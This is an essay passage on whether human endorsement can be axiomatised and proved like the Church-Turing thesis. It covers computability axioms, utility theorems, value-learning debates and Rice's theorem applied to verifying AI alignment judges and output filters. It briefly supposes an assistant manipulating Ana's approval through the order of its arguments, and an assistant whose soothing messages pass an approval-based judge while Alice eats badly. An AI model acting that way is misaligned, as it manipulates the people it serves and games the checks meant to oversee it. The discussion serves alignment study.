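Another way to prove a thesis is to derive it from axioms. Gödel suggested to Church that someone might state axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability, and logicians have since done so.

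Wilfried Sieg turned Turing's analysis into axioms based on two principles. A person calculating can immediately recognise only a limited number of configurations of symbols, and she can change only configurations that she immediately recognises. Sieg proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person working within these limits can compute.

Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, start from algorithms in general instead of a person with a pencil. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides both 48 and 18 illustrates their postulates. At each step, it replaces the pair with the smaller number and the remainder from dividing the larger by the smaller. This gives 48 and 18, then 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The four postulates are roughly these:

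1. An algorithm determines a sequence of states for each input. In Euclid's method, each pair of numbers is a state.
2. Only the structure of a state matters. Writing the pairs in Roman numerals would make no difference.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every step. The rule about remainders is the same however large the numbers are.
4. Only undeniably computable operations are available at the start. Anyone can find a remainder by repeated subtraction, but the algorithm can't start with a magic table showing which computer programs eventually stop.

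Gurevich had already proved that any algorithm satisfying the first three behaves exactly like an "abstract state machine", which repeatedly applies a fixed list of conditional instructions. Dershowitz and Gurevich added the fourth and proved that any algorithm for whole numbers that satisfies all four computes a recursive function. Since the recursive functions are the ones Turing machines compute, this gives the harder half of the Church-Turing thesis.

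The usual criticism is that this only "moves the goalpost", as Boker and Dershowitz put it. The thesis used to be that Turing machines capture effective calculation, and now it is that the postulates do. Supporters reply that every proof, including those in set theory, starts from unproved principles. The critics are right that a thesis remains, but the new one may be easier to judge. It is much easier to consider whether a method could need infinitely many instructions than to see all at once whether a Turing machine can imitate every possible method. Axioms help if people can accept them while still disagreeing about the thesis.

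The axioms also must not assume the conclusion. If "undeniably computable" in the fourth postulate just means "recursive", the proof is partly circular. Boker and Dershowitz see some circularity in the 2008 version and prefer their own, which requires the starting state to contain only finite data.

### Axioms for what Ana would endorse

Preferences already have well-known axioms, namely completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that any preferences satisfying them can be represented by numerical utilities. For example, Ana's best outcome might be choosing from a list of subscriptions and her worst might be losing the newspaper archive, with leaving everything alone in between. The best outcome then gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.

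By continuity, some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good to her as leaving everything alone. If that gamble has a 60% chance of the best outcome, leaving everything alone has a utility of 0.6. Suppose a coin toss decides between leaving everything alone and losing the archive. By independence, she likes the coin toss just as much if the equivalent gamble replaces leaving everything alone. The coin toss is therefore as good as a 30% chance of the best outcome (half of 60%), and has a utility of 0.3. Every option reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and she prefers the option with the higher chance.

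Mathematicians call this a representation theorem, and Sieg describes his result the same way. Anything that satisfies Sieg's axioms has an equivalent Turing machine, and any preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms have a utility function. But the Church-Turing thesis is about the whole class of functions that Turing machines compute, whereas a definition of what Ana would endorse has to pick out her utility function from all the others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not exclude any utility function, even that of someone who cares only about the number of paperclips in the world.

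The theorem therefore leaves open whose preferences to use and how to idealise them. Bob can be perfectly coherent both before and after he comes to believe conspiracy theories, so each version of him has a utility function, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other. The same is true of Ana before and after she reflects.

More axioms could narrow the choice. For example, they could require that Ana's verdict does not rest on false beliefs, that it does not depend on the order of the arguments, and that nobody has manipulated her. The first seems reasonable. The second is false of the actual Ana, so it would have to describe an improved Ana, and someone would have to choose the improvements. The third needs a definition of "manipulated".

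The fourth postulate defines algorithms by starting with steps that nobody disputes. The same approach may not work for manipulation, because a sequence of legitimate steps may not be legitimate, whereas any finite sequence of computable steps is computable. Correcting Ana's misreading of a bank statement is legitimate, and so is giving her one sound argument. But an assistant giving her two fair arguments could secure her approval for managing her subscriptions just by choosing which to present first.

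### Whether values are like physical laws

Researchers could specify a procedure for discovering people's values and have an AI carry it out, instead of proving a definition correct. Kosoy once outlined such a plan, which looks for the utility function that makes a person's behaviour most intelligent. A commenter objected that observation will reveal when a model predicts people's behaviour badly, but nothing would reveal that a procedure had extracted the wrong values. Its designers would therefore more or less have to solve cognitive science at the first attempt. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* supports this objection, since wrong values can fit a person's behaviour as well as the right ones.

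Kosoy replied with a thought experiment about intelligent aliens called the Zerg, whose values and biases differ from ours. She thinks thousands of brilliant people would eventually understand Zerg values well enough if the Zerg cooperated and the study lasted for generations. They could then do the same with a second species and a third. She compares this to discovering physical laws, a process she thinks mathematicians can already specify using Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours the simplest programs that fit the observations. By analogy, she argues, an exact procedure for discovering values should also exist, because otherwise nobody could understand even another human's values.

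Christiano, who joined the discussion, doubted that the comparison helps. He assumed powerful methods of inference and wanted to know what problem to apply them to. He didn't think even his own behaviour fitted a fixed ranking of outcomes. A person might consist of several processes with different preferences, or have preferences about her preferences that develop differently depending on the path her reflection takes.

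Christiano also asked what the procedure would find if it studied a committee. Kosoy showed that if the members already cooperate efficiently, a weighted sum of their utility functions explains what the committee does. Christiano answered that most real committees have not reached an efficient compromise, and that this assumption sidesteps the difficulty.

Kosoy then described a patient who starts out 90% confident in homeopathy. With no time to think, he takes the homeopathic pill even though an experiment has favoured conventional medicine. With time, he works out what the experiment implies and takes the conventional pill. Her procedure would give most weight to what he does after thinking, so it would infer that he values getting better. She hoped the procedure would recover the results of long reflection without anyone specifying the conditions for that reflection. However, she had no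 complete argument that the model fits people.

The example works because one of the pills is better and thinking helps the patient find out which. It does not cover Christiano's case, in which different paths of reflection lead to different values. Kosoy accepted that the definition might not be exact, but expected any reasonable way of extracting values to give similar results. *Why we need a theory of human values* argues that the results would be similar only in ordinary situations. In the extreme situations that an AI could create, what people choose, what they say they want and what they later regret could all imply different values.

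Kosoy's example of the aliens gives a good reason to think that outsiders can learn what others value. But the people studying the Zerg could ask them whether an account of their values seems right, a kind of feedback that physicists can't get. An exact version of the procedure would have to specify how much the answers count and whether the Zerg should reflect before giving them, so it would still need a definition of endorsement.

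### How endorsement differs from calculation

What Ana would endorse depends on contingent facts about her, unlike the sum of 478 and 256, which is 734 no matter who adds them. A proof of what she would endorse would therefore need premises that can only come from observation.

This does not rule out proof. Boker and Dershowitz distinguish the thesis about a person with pencil and paper from a physical thesis about what people can compute with any device. Robin Gandy derived a version of the physical thesis from principles based on two assumptions, that atoms have a minimum size and that signals have a maximum speed. Pablo Arrighi and Gilles Dowek later extended his proof to quantum theory by replacing the principles that fail there. Proofs like these are conditional, and physicists can investigate whether the conditions hold. A theorem about endorsement could similarly assume that a person's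 reflection has certain features, and psychologists could investigate whether Ana's reflection has them.

Determining what Ana would endorse also requires a value judgment. Psychologists who could predict how she would respond to the arguments in any order might still disagree about how she ought to reflect, and so about which response should count. Calculation has standards too, but the method of addition determines what counts as a mistake. An axiom could specify how Ana should reflect, but people who disagree about that would probably disagree about the axiom.

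Finally, showing people a definition of what they would endorse may change what they endorse. Suppose a program applies the definition and tells Ana whether she will endorse a plan. Either answer will probably be wrong if Ana dislikes being predictable, so that hearing "yes" lowers the chance that she endorses the plan to 20% and hearing "no" raises it to 80%.

The program might do better by stating a probability, *p*. If Ana's chance of endorsing the plan after hearing *p* is 0.8 − 0.6*p*, an answer of 50% is accurate, because 0.8 − 0.3 is 0.5. The program could also keep its answer secret, but Ana would then be reflecting without knowing what the system acting for her had concluded, which she arguably should know. Addition does not have this problem, because learning about Turing machines does not change the sum of two numbers.

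### Proving that a system satisfies the definition

Even with a correct definition, showing that a particular AI system satisfied it would require a separate proof. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits such proofs. It applies to properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

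*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a "judge function", which looks at an input and an output and returns true or false. The paper asks whether a verifier could determine, for any AI system, whether the judge would accept all its outputs. Given such a verifier, someone could build a system that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. If the verifier passes the system, the system produces an output the judge rejects, and if the verifier fails it, the judge accepts all its outputs, so the verifier is wrong either way.

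This does not show that the definition behind the judge is wrong. Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether it will keep printing forever, and this did not weaken his argument that his definition captures what calculation is.

As Fox emphasises, the theorem rules out a single test for all programs, but not proofs about particular ones. It also applies only to what a program computes, not how. Two programs might always give the same answers, one within a second and the other after a year, so the theorem doesn't cover the property of answering within a second.

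Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no general test could identify intelligent machines. Fox replies that intelligence probably depends partly on speed, in which case Rice's theorem alone does not prove their claim. But Fox also proves that some properties outside the theorem's scope are undecidable.

Developers can also avoid the problem by building systems that are easy to verify. Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that checks each output with the judge and replaces any rejected output with one that the judge accepts. If the system and the judge always finish running, this guarantees that the filtered system satisfies the judge. An agent that runs a model in a loop might never finish, so they would limit its number of steps. The main drawback is that a system that often falls back on the replacement may not be very useful.

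Melo and colleagues take the judge function as given and say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. If a developer used a judge that accepts whatever Alice would approve of at the end, her assistant's soothing messages would pass. The proof that the assistant satisfied its judge would be correct, but Alice would still be eating badly.
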